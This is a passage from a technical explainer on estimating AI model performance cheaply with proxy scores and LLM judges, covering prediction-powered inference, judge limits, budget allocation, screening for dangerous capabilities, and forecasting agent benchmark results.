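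Cross-fitting is the usual remedy. The evaluator splits the labelled sample in half, estimates the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Each weight is independent of the grades it adjusts, so the estimate is exactly unbiased. But each weight comes from only half the data, so the Gaussian threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labelled items and 0.21 for 50. In the AlphaFold experiment, the cross-fitted version needed about 20 labels to beat the labels alone, twice as many as the version that estimated and applied the weight on the same labels. For comparing two systems, Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the differences and re-estimates the weight each time. Its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even with 20 items, but it detected real differences somewhat less often.

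An evaluator can also choose the weight before seeing the labels. PPI is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with many proxy scores a fixed weight reduces the variance if it has the right sign and is less than twice the best weight. In the assistant example, the best weight of about 0.62 gives 0.625 times the experts' variance, and a weight of 0.5 chosen in advance gives 0.64 times. By the Gaussian formula, cross-fitting on 20 labels would give about 0.78 times. If the two scores are equally spread out, a weight of 0.5 helps whenever their correlation exceeds 0.25. For very small samples, choosing the weight in advance is probably better than cross-fitting, unless the evaluator has little idea how good the proxy is.

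Mani and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators state a plausible range for the proxy's accuracy and calculate which method does best within it. In their example with right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ did best across the whole range when there were 50 labels, but no single method did when there were only 20.

### High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking

Dorner and colleagues study how high the correlation r in the 1 − r² rule is likely to be when a language model judges a new model that may be better than the judge. In their set-up, each output has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge gives it a cheap score of 0 or 1. The set-up has three parameters: the new model's true average score b, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the share of bad outputs that it fails.

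High agreement with humans, which people often cite to defend automated judges, doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with the true scores on 85% of outputs, its average score for a model could be as much as 15 points too high or too low when all its mistakes go in the same direction. It could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so 85% agreement guarantees a correct ranking only for models more than 30 points apart. The best models often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing their order would take agreement above 99% for every model.

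A good judge can still reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each question has a yes or no answer, and the judge marks a model's answer as right if it matches the judge's own. The judge is right on 80% of the questions. Model A is right on all of those and on another 5% of the full set, while model B is right on all of those and on another 15%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. As a result, A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

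Good classifiers tend to succeed on the same items, with the better one also getting right some that the weaker one misses. Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, judge the ten best models on a public leaderboard for that test. The resulting ranking was heavily distorted. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made its mistakes at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly. The distortion depends on whether the judge's mistakes differ from model to model, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

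High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed either. Suppose experts would accept 95% of a model's answers and a judge passes 95% of them at random. The two agree about 90% of the time and the judge has no bias, but its scores are uncorrelated with the experts' and so don't reduce that number. A better guide is the average of the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it fails. For the random judge, this average is 50%, which is chance level.

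### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

Given enough labels, PPI restores correct rankings because it measures the judge's bias separately for each model. Dorner and colleagues prove, in their main theorem, a limit on how many labels this can save. If the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own average score b, then r² is at most one half, and PPI can at most double the effective sample size, however many outputs the judge marks.

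Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge catches all ten wrong answers in every hundred, and its own ten mistakes are all false alarms. It therefore flags 20 answers, half of which are wrong. The 80 answers it passes are all right, so they have no remaining variance. Each flagged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, which gives a variance of 0.25. The average remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so the effective sample size rises by a factor of 0.09/0.05 = 1.8.

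The general proof follows the same idea:

1. Convert each verdict into the probability p that the answer is right, given that verdict. The variance that remains is p(1 − p).
2. Someone who guessed "right" with probability p would be wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). The remaining variance is therefore half the error rate of such guesses.
3. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, this error rate is at least 1 − b, the model's own error rate. (The paper proves separately that converting verdicts into probabilities preserves this condition.) The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2.
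4. The variance without the judge is b(1 − b). The judge can therefore increase the effective sample size by a factor of at most 2b, which never exceeds 2.

The limit is lower for weaker models. If a model scores 70%, a judge that is no more accurate than the model can increase the effective sample size by a factor of at most 1.4.

The same grader can also become less useful as models improve. When the assistant in the example gets half its answers right, the grader's correlation with the experts is 0.61, and using it reduces the number of expert grades needed by 38%. If a later version gets 90% right and the grader's error rates stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.49 and the reduction to 24%, even though the grader's agreement with the experts rises from 80% to 88%.

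Dorner and colleagues checked the theory by calculating the correlation between true and cheap scores on existing benchmarks, then converting it into the largest possible gain. On MMLU, they used the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B, so the limit seems to hold somewhat beyond its formal condition. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot responses, the researchers compared GPT-4's choices with the majority vote of human experts for six models. The gain approached two for some models but never reached it.

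They also let a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, this increased the gain for every model. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The theorem doesn't depend on their age, but its main condition compares how well the judge marks with how well the model performs, so it has to be checked for each new pair. The comparison makes most sense when marking is about as hard as the task itself. If marking is much easier, or if someone has trained a specialised grader on plenty of data, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. A judge with a fraction ε of the model's error rate can increase the effective sample size by up to a factor of 2/ε, so one with a quarter of the model's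 error rate might increase it by up to a factor of eight. A strong judge can also save many labels when evaluating small, cheap models, which people still need to do.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator picks items for labelling uniformly at random. Dividing the items into groups could help if the judge is better than the model on some groups, but this was rare on MMLU. The gain stayed below two in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

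Finally, the theorem applies only to unbiased estimates that treat each model separately. An evaluator who assumes that a judge has about the same bias on similar models could save more labels, but the result would be wrong if that assumption were wrong.

### A test on machine translation

Gao and colleagues tested prediction-powered evaluation on the common task of judging whether one system is better than another and by how much. They used six datasets from the 2022–2024 rounds of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Each dataset contains 1,098 to 1,955 source texts translated by 11 to 17 systems, with human scores for every translation and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

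Because every text had human scores, they could check each method's estimates. For each pair of systems, they treated the average difference in human scores over the whole dataset as the true difference. They then drew a random sample of texts, kept the human scores for 20 to 200 of them and hid the human scores for another 800. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true difference.

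Intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model as the grader, were very narrow but contained the true value only about 30% of the time. Correcting GEMBA with human scores produced intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than those from human scores alone. The correction also worked with BLEU, an old metric based on word overlap, but the more accurate MetricX narrowed the intervals much more.

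To compare metrics, the paper defines a Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of systems, it squares the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. The average over all pairs is roughly the share of human annotation the metric would save at the same precision. As a check, the paper counts how many human scores each metric actually saved in reaching 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Across metrics, these counts correlated with the ratio at between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset.

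| Dataset | Annotation saved by the best metric |
|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% |

These savings are far below the 50% that doubling the effective sample size would bring. For a fixed number of human scores, they correspond to intervals about 5–10% narrower. BLEU would save only 1.3% on the English–German data. The best metrics are worth using because they cost almost nothing to run, but evaluators would still need more than 80% of the human annotation.

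One reason is that metrics predict the difference between two systems' scores less well than the scores themselves. Averaged over metrics and pairs, the correlations were 0.17–0.25 for differences and 0.27–0.43 for individual systems. This is probably because some texts are hard for every system. A metric that reflects this difficulty predicts each system's score better, but the shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

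Having humans score both systems on the same texts often mattered more than the choice of metric. With prediction-powered estimates, using different texts for each system roughly doubled the variance or increased it further on the three 2022 datasets, and raised it by 11–12% on the two 2023 datasets. An evaluator with little money should therefore arrange paired comparisons before looking for a better metric.

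A metric that ranks systems well may save little annotation. On the English–Chinese data, GEMBA's average scores for the systems correlated with the human averages at 0.97, but using it would save only 9% of the annotation, half as much as the best metric. The correction uses the variation between individual texts, and averaging each system's scores removes most of it.

The study treats the human scores as exact and doesn't model disagreement between annotators. The experiments cover only translation, so the savings may differ on other tasks.

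### Modelling the judge's error rates

PPI estimates the judge's average error without separating false positives from false negatives. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the rate of each. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the assistant example, the expected automated score is 30% plus 0.6 times the true share, so the evaluator subtracts 30 percentage points and divides by 0.6, which turns a score of 60% into 50%.

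Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. If the rates come from the same random labelled sample that PPI++ would use, and there are many automated grades, the Rogan–Gladen variance in large samples is the PPI++ variance divided by r². In the assistant example, the Rogan–Gladen correction with 100 expert grades would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, compared with 5 points for the expert grades alone. The correction is more precise than the expert grades alone only when r exceeds about 0.71.

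The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the true share changes, because the grader's error rates may stay the same. For the improved assistant, whose automated score was 84%, subtracting the old bias gave the wrong answer, but this correction gives the right one, (84 − 30)/0.6 = 90%. It suits evaluators who have to reuse labels from an earlier version, as long as the grader detects the new version's mistakes as reliably as the old one's. With a fresh random sample, PPI++ is more precise and doesn't need that assumption.

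Constrained maximum likelihood estimates the true share and both error rates together. It finds the values that best explain the labelled and unlabelled grades, while keeping the error rates within limits the evaluator sets in advance, such as requiring that the grader pass at least 80% of good answers. Without such limits, it can't beat PPI with the best weight in large samples, because of the Cramér–Rao result. Any further gain has to come from the limits, and the estimate will be biased if they exclude the grader's true error rates.

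## Deciding how many direct measurements to pay for

The examples so far took the number of expert grades as given. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose that number, and the money spent on one expert grade could have paid for many automated ones. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) calculate which split gives the most precise unbiased estimate for a given budget. Earlier work on choosing which items to measure directly fixed the ratio of direct measurements to proxy scores in advance, without determining what it should be.

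### The best share of items to measure directly

In their set-up, every item gets a proxy score and has a probability p of also getting a direct measurement. The evaluator then corrects the average proxy score as in PPI. For each item with both scores, they subtract the proxy score from the direct one. They add up these differences, divide the sum by p times the total number of items, and add the result to the average proxy score.

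The best value of p depends on three numbers:

- V, the variance of the direct scores;
- M, the mean squared difference between the direct score and the proxy score on the same item;
- k, the cost of a proxy score divided by the cost of a direct measurement.

If a direct measurement costs one unit, T items cost T(p + k) on average, and the variance of the estimate is (V − M + M/p)/T. A budget of B units therefore pays for B/(p + k) items and gives a variance of

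(p + k)(V − M + M/p)/B.

A higher p makes each item more expensive but reduces the M/p term. Setting the slope to zero gives the best share,

p* = √[k × M/(V − M)],

and a minimum variance of (√M + √[k(V − M)])²/B. The budget doesn't appear in the formula for p*, so the best share is the same for a small evaluation as for a large one.

Suppose an expert grade costs $10 and an automated one 10 cents, so k is 0.01. V is 0.25, the largest possible value for right-or-wrong grades, and the two graders disagree on 10% of answers, so M is 0.10. Then p* is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or about 8%. A budget of $1,000 pays for automated grades on 1,091 answers and expert grades on 89 of them, or for 100 expert grades alone. Using both kinds of grade roughly halves the error variance and reduces the standard error from 5 points to about 3.5. Reaching the same precision with expert grades alone would take about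 198 of them and cost nearly $2,000.

The evaluator doesn't need to get the share exactly right. In this example, measuring 4% or 20% of the answers directly gives a variance only 5–8% above the minimum, while measuring 1% gives a variance about 60% above it.

### When the proxy is not worth buying

The more often the proxy is wrong, the larger the share that needs direct measurement. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best share reaches 100% when M is at least V/(1 + k), which is 0.2475 in the example. For comparison, giving every answer the average expert grade would produce a mean squared error of V, or 0.25.

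That condition compares only designs in which the evaluator pays for a proxy score on every item. The evaluator could instead spend the whole budget on direct measurements, for a variance of V/B. The minimum variance above is lower than this only if M is less than V × [(1 − k)/(1 + k)]², so the proxy is worth buying only under this stricter condition. When the proxy is very cheap, the two limits on M are almost the same (0.240 and 0.2475 in the example). But if a proxy score costs a quarter as much as a direct measurement, the stricter limit is 0.36V and the paper's is 0.8V.

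The table keeps M at 40% of V, as in the example, and varies the proxy's cost.

| Cost of a proxy score relative to a direct measurement | Best share to measure directly | Variance compared with direct measurements alone | Correlation needed for the proxy to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 1.04 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the evaluator would do better to drop the proxy, although the paper's formula recommends measuring 41% of items directly. This matters for automated judges that reason at length or read long transcripts, because they may cost an appreciable fraction of what a human grade costs. The required correlations also fit Neyman's examples. The cheap question was worth asking when an interview cost forty times as much, which requires a correlation of 0.31, but not when an interview cost four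 times as much, which requires 0.80.

The last column assumes that the evaluator has first calibrated the proxy by replacing each proxy score with the average direct score of the items that received it. Without calibration, M includes any constant offset, so a proxy that is consistently one point too low looks worse than it is. The automated grader from the assistant example disagrees with the experts on 20% of answers. At a cost ratio of 0.01, using its raw grades with the best share would lower the variance by only 12% compared with using experts alone. Experts accept 75% of the answers it passes and 12.5% of those it fails. Replacing "pass" with 0.75 and "fail" with 0.125 lowers M from 0.20 to about 0.16 and makes the variance 27% lower than with experts alone.

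### Measuring where the proxy is likely to be wrong

A proxy is usually less accurate on some items than on others, so the active version of the method gives each item its own probability of a direct measurement instead of using the same probability for all of them. This probability is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on the item, so an item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be measured directly. If the expected error exceeds a certain threshold, the evaluator always measures the item directly.

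The estimate remains unbiased because the evaluator divides each observed difference by that item's probability of being measured directly. If an item had a 5% chance of direct measurement, its difference is multiplied by 20. Every item needs some chance of selection, however high the proxy's confidence.

Suppose that in the example above, the automated grader is wrong on 2% of easy answers and 18% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so the average is still 10%. The best policy sends 3.7% of the easy answers and 11% of the hard ones to the experts, and the variance falls from 0.50 to 0.41 times that of expert grades alone. But this requires the evaluator to know which answers are hard. An evaluator who confused the two groups would have a variance of 0.90 times that of expert grades alone, and would have done much better by sending the same share of both groups to the experts. Overconfidence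 in the grader's accuracy increases the variance because a rare direct measurement that reveals a large error gets a very large weight.

Angelopoulos and colleagues usually estimate the expected error from the proxy's confidence. If the proxy gives a probability g that an answer is good, and its probabilities are accurate, the expected squared error is g(1 − g). This is highest when g is 0.5 and zero when g is 0 or 1.

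They tested the policies on datasets that already had both kinds of score. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' comparisons of chatbot responses, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The strong rater was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so no human grades were involved, and the proxy was a small Gemma model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget required by the strong rater alone. When the data included only the comparisons where the proxy was most or least certain, the active policy needed about 50%, but its advantage over the best fixed share was much larger.

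Two of the other datasets used human ratings as the direct measurement. On the question-answering dataset, both policies beat human ratings alone, but the active policy was only slightly better than the fixed-share policy. On the dataset of summaries in several languages, both gains were small because the proxy was poor, and they would have stayed small even if the evaluator had known the proxy's error on every item.

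On several datasets, a policy based on the proxy's actual errors would have done much better than the one based on its confidence. The active method therefore has more potential than these results show, but reaching it would require a judge that reliably flags its own errors, which may be hard to obtain. The fixed share improved on direct measurement alone in all the experiments and is the safer default.

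### Starting without knowing the proxy's error

The formulas use V and M, and the evaluator can't calculate M without some items that have both scores. One solution is to take V and M from a similar evaluation. The 40% and 50% figures come from this approach, using values from comparisons between other models in the same collection. This approach suits a benchmark to which people keep adding models, provided the judge is about as reliable on each new model as on the earlier ones.

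The alternative is a burn-in, in which the evaluator measures the first items directly, estimates V and M from them, and then starts sampling. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 items and kept these measurements in the final estimate, weighted by their precision, so the money wasn't lost. The policies still did better than direct measurement alone, but by a smaller margin.

With a 200-item burn-in, the proxy can't save money on small evaluations. For right-or-wrong grades, a standard error of 5 points takes at most 100 direct measurements, half the burn-in. The burn-in alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the proxy saves money only for evaluators who need more precision than that. An evaluator with a small budget could instead guess M from experience and start with a fixed share of 10% or 20%, since the variance changes little when the share is moderately wrong.

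### Choosing among several proxies

Evaluators can often choose between a small judge, a large judge and a large judge that reasons before answering. The most accurate judge may not be the best use of the budget, and a combination may be better than any single judge. Cowen-Breen and colleagues extend the budget problem to this case with a method called MultiPPI.

For every subset of the available raters, counting the direct measurement as a rater, the method sets how many items those raters score together and how much weight each score gets. It minimises the variance of the final estimate while keeping the estimate unbiased and the total cost within the budget. The solution depends only on the costs and on the variances and covariances of the scores, and standard convex optimisation software can find it. If the covariances are known, no other method that stays within the budget, including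 biased ones, has a lower worst-case mean squared error over all distributions with those covariances.

A small calculation shows why the best mix should depend on the budget. Suppose 250 items already have human labels and scores from two judges. The cheap judge's scores cost 0.1 units each and have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, while the expensive judge's scores cost 1 unit each and have a correlation of 0.7. As the previous section showed, N further scores from a proxy lower the variance by a fraction r²N/(N + n), where r is the proxy's correlation with the labels and n is the number of labelled items.

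| Budget for further scores | Cheap judge only | Expensive judge only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 500 scores, variance 17% lower | 50 scores, variance 8% lower |
| 1,000 units | 10,000 scores, variance 24% lower | 1,000 scores, variance 39% lower |

The expensive judge becomes the better choice at a budget of about 210 units. With 50 units, the evaluator can afford too few of its scores for its higher correlation to matter. With 1,000 units, buying more scores from the cheap judge barely helps, because its low correlation is now the limiting factor.

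Cowen-Breen and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments, each with 250 labelled items and a varying budget for automated scores:

- On Chatbot Arena, with human preferences as the target, MultiPPI relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the budget was small and used it together with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro when the budget was large. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because it correlated with the human labels no better than Flash did.
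- On a set of mathematical proofs, the judges were the same model stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. The mix moved from the shortest reasoning to a cascade, in which human labels correct a costly judge and the costly judge's scores correct a cheaper one.
- On factual claims in biographies, the judges were groups of one to three copies of a small model that debated for one or two rounds. Adding a copy improved accuracy more than adding a round. The target here was a larger model's majority verdict, not human judgment.

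At every budget, MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than every alternative tested, including PPI++ with each judge separately and with all judges at once. Longer reasoning on the proofs raised the judge's correlation with the labels but didn't generally reduce its bias, so even the most expensive judge needed correcting.

These experiments fixed the number of human labels, so they show how to divide money among automated judges but not how many labels to buy. The number of labels still affected the 95% intervals. In the biography experiment, the intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets. MultiPPI uses its labels twice, as PPI++ does, and the problem disappeared when the number of labels grew with the budget.

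### One set of labels for several systems

Teams often compare several versions of a system, and measuring each one directly multiplies the cost. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) collects direct scores for only one version and uses them to learn a curve that converts the judge's score, and optionally the length of the response, into the expected direct score. It then applies the curve to every version.

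Their main test used about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, one of them instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the direct scores, so this test also compared a cheap model with an expensive one. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, cost about a sixteenth as much. With direct scores for about 250 responses, 5% of one system's total, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring every response with GPT-5.

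The 99% figure is the best case, and the average over all the sample sizes and label shares tested was 94%, compared with 91% for the judge's uncorrected scores. The five systems make only ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful system. The labels helped more with estimating each system's quality. With the unhelpful system excluded, the typical error fell from 0.083 to about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals around the uncorrected scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time.

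Landesberg and Narayan also give a square-root rule for the number of labels. The variance of the estimate has a part a/n, which shrinks with the number of judge scores n, and a part b/m, which shrinks with the number of labels m. For a fixed budget, the best ratio of labels to judge scores is

m/n = √(k × b/a).

The formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues is the special case in which a is V − M and b is M. At the optimum, the evaluator splits spending between labels and judge scores in proportion to their contributions to the variance. If labels account for a larger share of the variance than of the spending, the evaluator should buy more of them.

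By this test, labeling 5% of the prompts is too little for estimating how good a single system is. With 1,000 prompts and 5% labels, uncertainty in the curve contributed about nine times as much variance as everything else, but the labels cost only 0.8 times as much as the judge scores. With these figures, the rule gives a best share of about 17%. The same money would then buy about 490 judge scores and 82 labels instead of 1,000 and 50, and the variance would be about 25% lower. A 5% share can still be enough for ranking systems, probably because they all use the same curve and its errors partly cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's.

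The low cost depends on the curve holding for systems that contributed no labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this with 50 to 200 direct scores per system. The check showed that the curve overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31. At the prices in their test, checking all four unlabelled systems would add $0.44 to $1.76, making the method 9–12 times cheaper than full scoring instead of 14 times.

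They also compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen correction on preference data, using the same number of labels for each. Their intervals were about nine times narrower, partly because the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces the judge's score to a yes or no. But when 30% of the labels in the calibration sample were positive, compared with 51% in the test data, their estimate was 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate had almost no bias. An evaluator who can't choose a representative calibration sample may therefore get a better estimate from the Rogan–Gladen correction, despite its wider intervals.

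### Screening

Sometimes a developer needs to know whether a particular model has a dangerous capability, which an average over many items doesn't show. The developer can run a cheap test on every model and pay for an expensive test only if the cheap one suggests that the model may have the capability.

Suppose 5% of models have the capability. The cheap test flags 90% of those that have it (its sensitivity) and 20% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 models:

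| | Has the capability | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has the capability is 45/235, or about 19%, compared with 5/765, or about 0.65%, for an unflagged model. A flag is weak evidence by itself, because about four in five are false alarms, but it is a good reason to run the expensive test. By testing only the flagged models, the developer avoids more than three quarters of the expensive tests and misses one dangerous model in ten.

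Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a miss. Testing all 765 unflagged models would find five more with the capability, or one per 153 tests, assuming the expensive test makes no mistakes. If missing a dangerous model costs more than 153 times as much as an expensive test, the developer should test every model. A less drastic option is to lower the score at which the cheap test flags a model. If this raised sensitivity to 98% and the false-positive rate to 50%, the developer would miss one capable model instead of five but would run 524 expensive tests instead of 235.

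AI developers use this design in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that serve as proxies for a capability threshold, and deep dives, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by human experts. OpenAI sets indicator scores for the automated tests in advance. An internal advisory group reviews the results and can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

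Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, which is meant to signal that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a trigger that was even cheaper to check. Anthropic committed to a comprehensive assessment when a model used at least four times the effective training compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026.

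The error rates of such screens are hard to measure. If a developer runs the expensive test only on flagged models, it never finds out how many dangerous models the screen missed. It could test some unflagged models at random, as the active method does with items on which the proxy is confident. But if 0.65% of unflagged models are dangerous, it would have to test about 150 of them to expect to find one, and no developer releases that many frontier models. Developers therefore have to rely largely on judgment to estimate the screen's sensitivity, which is a reason to set the cheap test's threshold low.

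A negative result also becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of all models had the capability, the same cheap test would still flag 90% of those that had it, but about 11% of unflagged models would have it instead of 0.65%. A developer that expects its next model to be close to a dangerous threshold has good reason to run the expensive test regardless of the cheap test's result.

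## Predicting a new model from proxies calibrated on earlier models

Prediction-powered inference doesn't work when nobody has measured the new model directly, or even trained it yet. Forecasters then have to use a calibration set of earlier models, usually by regressing the target on the proxy.

### A forecast from eight models

Suppose eight earlier models have both a benchmark score, which is the proxy, and an expert-graded score, which is the target.

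| Benchmark score | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 22 | 22 | 29 | 38 | 41 | 42 | 50 | 56 |

The least-squares line through these points is the benchmark score minus 20. For a new model with benchmark score x₀, the forecast is therefore ŷ₀ = x₀ − 20, and the 95% prediction interval is

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²].

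Here n is 8, x̄ is the old models' average benchmark score, 57.5, and s is the typical distance of the old models from the line, 2.4 points. The multiplier t is 2.45 for eight models and falls towards 1.96 as the calibration set grows. The three terms under the square root account for the new model's scatter around the line (the 1), uncertainty about the line's height (1/n), and uncertainty about its slope (the last term). An error in the slope matters more the further the new model's benchmark score is from the old models' average.

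| New model's benchmark score | Forecast expert score | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | ±6.2 |
| 75 (the best old model's score) | 55 | ±6.9 |
| 90 | 70 | ±8.5 |
| 100 | 80 | ±9.8 |

In the middle of the range, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new model's own scatter around the line, so adding more old models would narrow the interval only a little. At a benchmark score of 100, the interval is about as wide as the one from 100 expert grades in the assistant example. This forecast needs no new expert grades, but it depends on the line continuing straight for another 25 points.

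The formula also treats the eight models as independent. If four of them are versions of the same model, they probably fall on the same side of the line, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Why a high R² says little about stronger models

R² is the share of the variation in the old models' expert scores that the line accounts for. In the example it is 0.97, but it only measures the fit for benchmark scores between 40 and 75. A logarithmic curve fits the same eight data points almost as well, with an R² of 0.96, and stays within 2 points of the line over that range. At a benchmark score of 100, however, the curve predicts an expert score of 69 and the line predicts 80. The curve's prediction falls just outside the line's prediction interval, because the interval allows for error in the slope but assumes that the relation is straight.

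In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used early training checkpoints of a language model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its final accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. All the curves they compared fit the early checkpoints well (R² above 0.9), but at the end of training, about 18 times further on, the curve based on the model's loss (its error in predicting the next word) was off by 9 points, while another was off by only 0.3. They also cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of such curves for downstream tasks extrapolate reliably.

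Leaving out one old model at a time and predicting it from the others is a better check than R², but most of the omitted models lie between others in the set. Leaving out the strongest models, or all those released after a certain date, is a better test of how well the method predicts stronger models.

### When developers change how they train models

The method assumes that the relation between proxy and target is the same for the new model as for the earlier models. A new training method can break this assumption even if the new model's proxy score is well within the range of the earlier models' scores.

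Suppose a developer starts training on many problems that resemble the benchmark's, which adds 10 points to the benchmark score and nothing to the expert score. A new model that would have scored 60 on the benchmark now scores 70, so the line gives a forecast of 50, with an interval from about 43 to 57, but the true expert score is 40. The formula can't detect this error, because a score of 70 isn't unusual. Adding more old models wouldn't help, because they would all predate the change.

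One direct measurement of a model trained the new way would reveal the problem. The forecaster could then apply the same ten-point correction to the next such model. If that model also scored 70 on the benchmark, the forecast would be 40 ± 8.2, with the extra width coming from estimating the shift from a single model. This assumes the shift is the same for both models.

### Early forecasts from public benchmarks

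In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used public benchmark results to predict how models would perform on harder tasks. They summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks in a few underlying capability scores and based their predictions on these. They reported that simple benchmarks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, working through many-step tasks with tools. Capability indices use a similar idea.

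In February 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared six such routes in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Each route started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted either a common factor in benchmark results or a rating based on human preferences between chatbots. The researchers backtested the routes on 38 models from a public leaderboard, then used the one from release date through the chatbot rating to forecast agents' results at the beginning of 2026.

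For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents that developers had done little to optimise. The first forecast was somewhat too high, since Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The second was much too low. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line, which is probably the closest equivalent.

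The forecast was therefore roughly right for the best agents, but the predicted gap between them and simple agents was 33 points, while the actual gap was about 7. A likely reason is that developers began training models to reason at length and use tools, so the models needed less help from the software around them. The Apollo researchers had warned that their approach did not account for recent progress from letting models think for longer and might be too conservative.

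### Replacing agent tasks with short questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts models' results on four agent benchmarks from their results on short questions that need no tools. The questions come from 19 existing benchmarks, and the calibration set has 14 models. *PACE* selects 100 questions using two criteria. The first is how closely the models' results on a question follow their scores on the agent benchmark. The second combines this with how much the question contributes to the main patterns across all the questions. A regression then converts results on the 100 questions into a forecast.

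To test this, they left out one model at a time, then chose the questions and fit the regression again using the other 13. The rank correlation in the table below compares only the order of the models and equals 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web browsing) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
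| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600 at the paper's prices, while most of the short questions cost less than two cents each. But the forecaster could also save money by running a small part of the agent benchmark. For a model that solves half the tasks, a random sample of about 110 tasks estimates the score with an average error of 3.8 points, the same as PACE's average over the four benchmarks. The sample would cost about $130 at SWE-bench Verified's prices, and it works regardless of how the developer trained the model.

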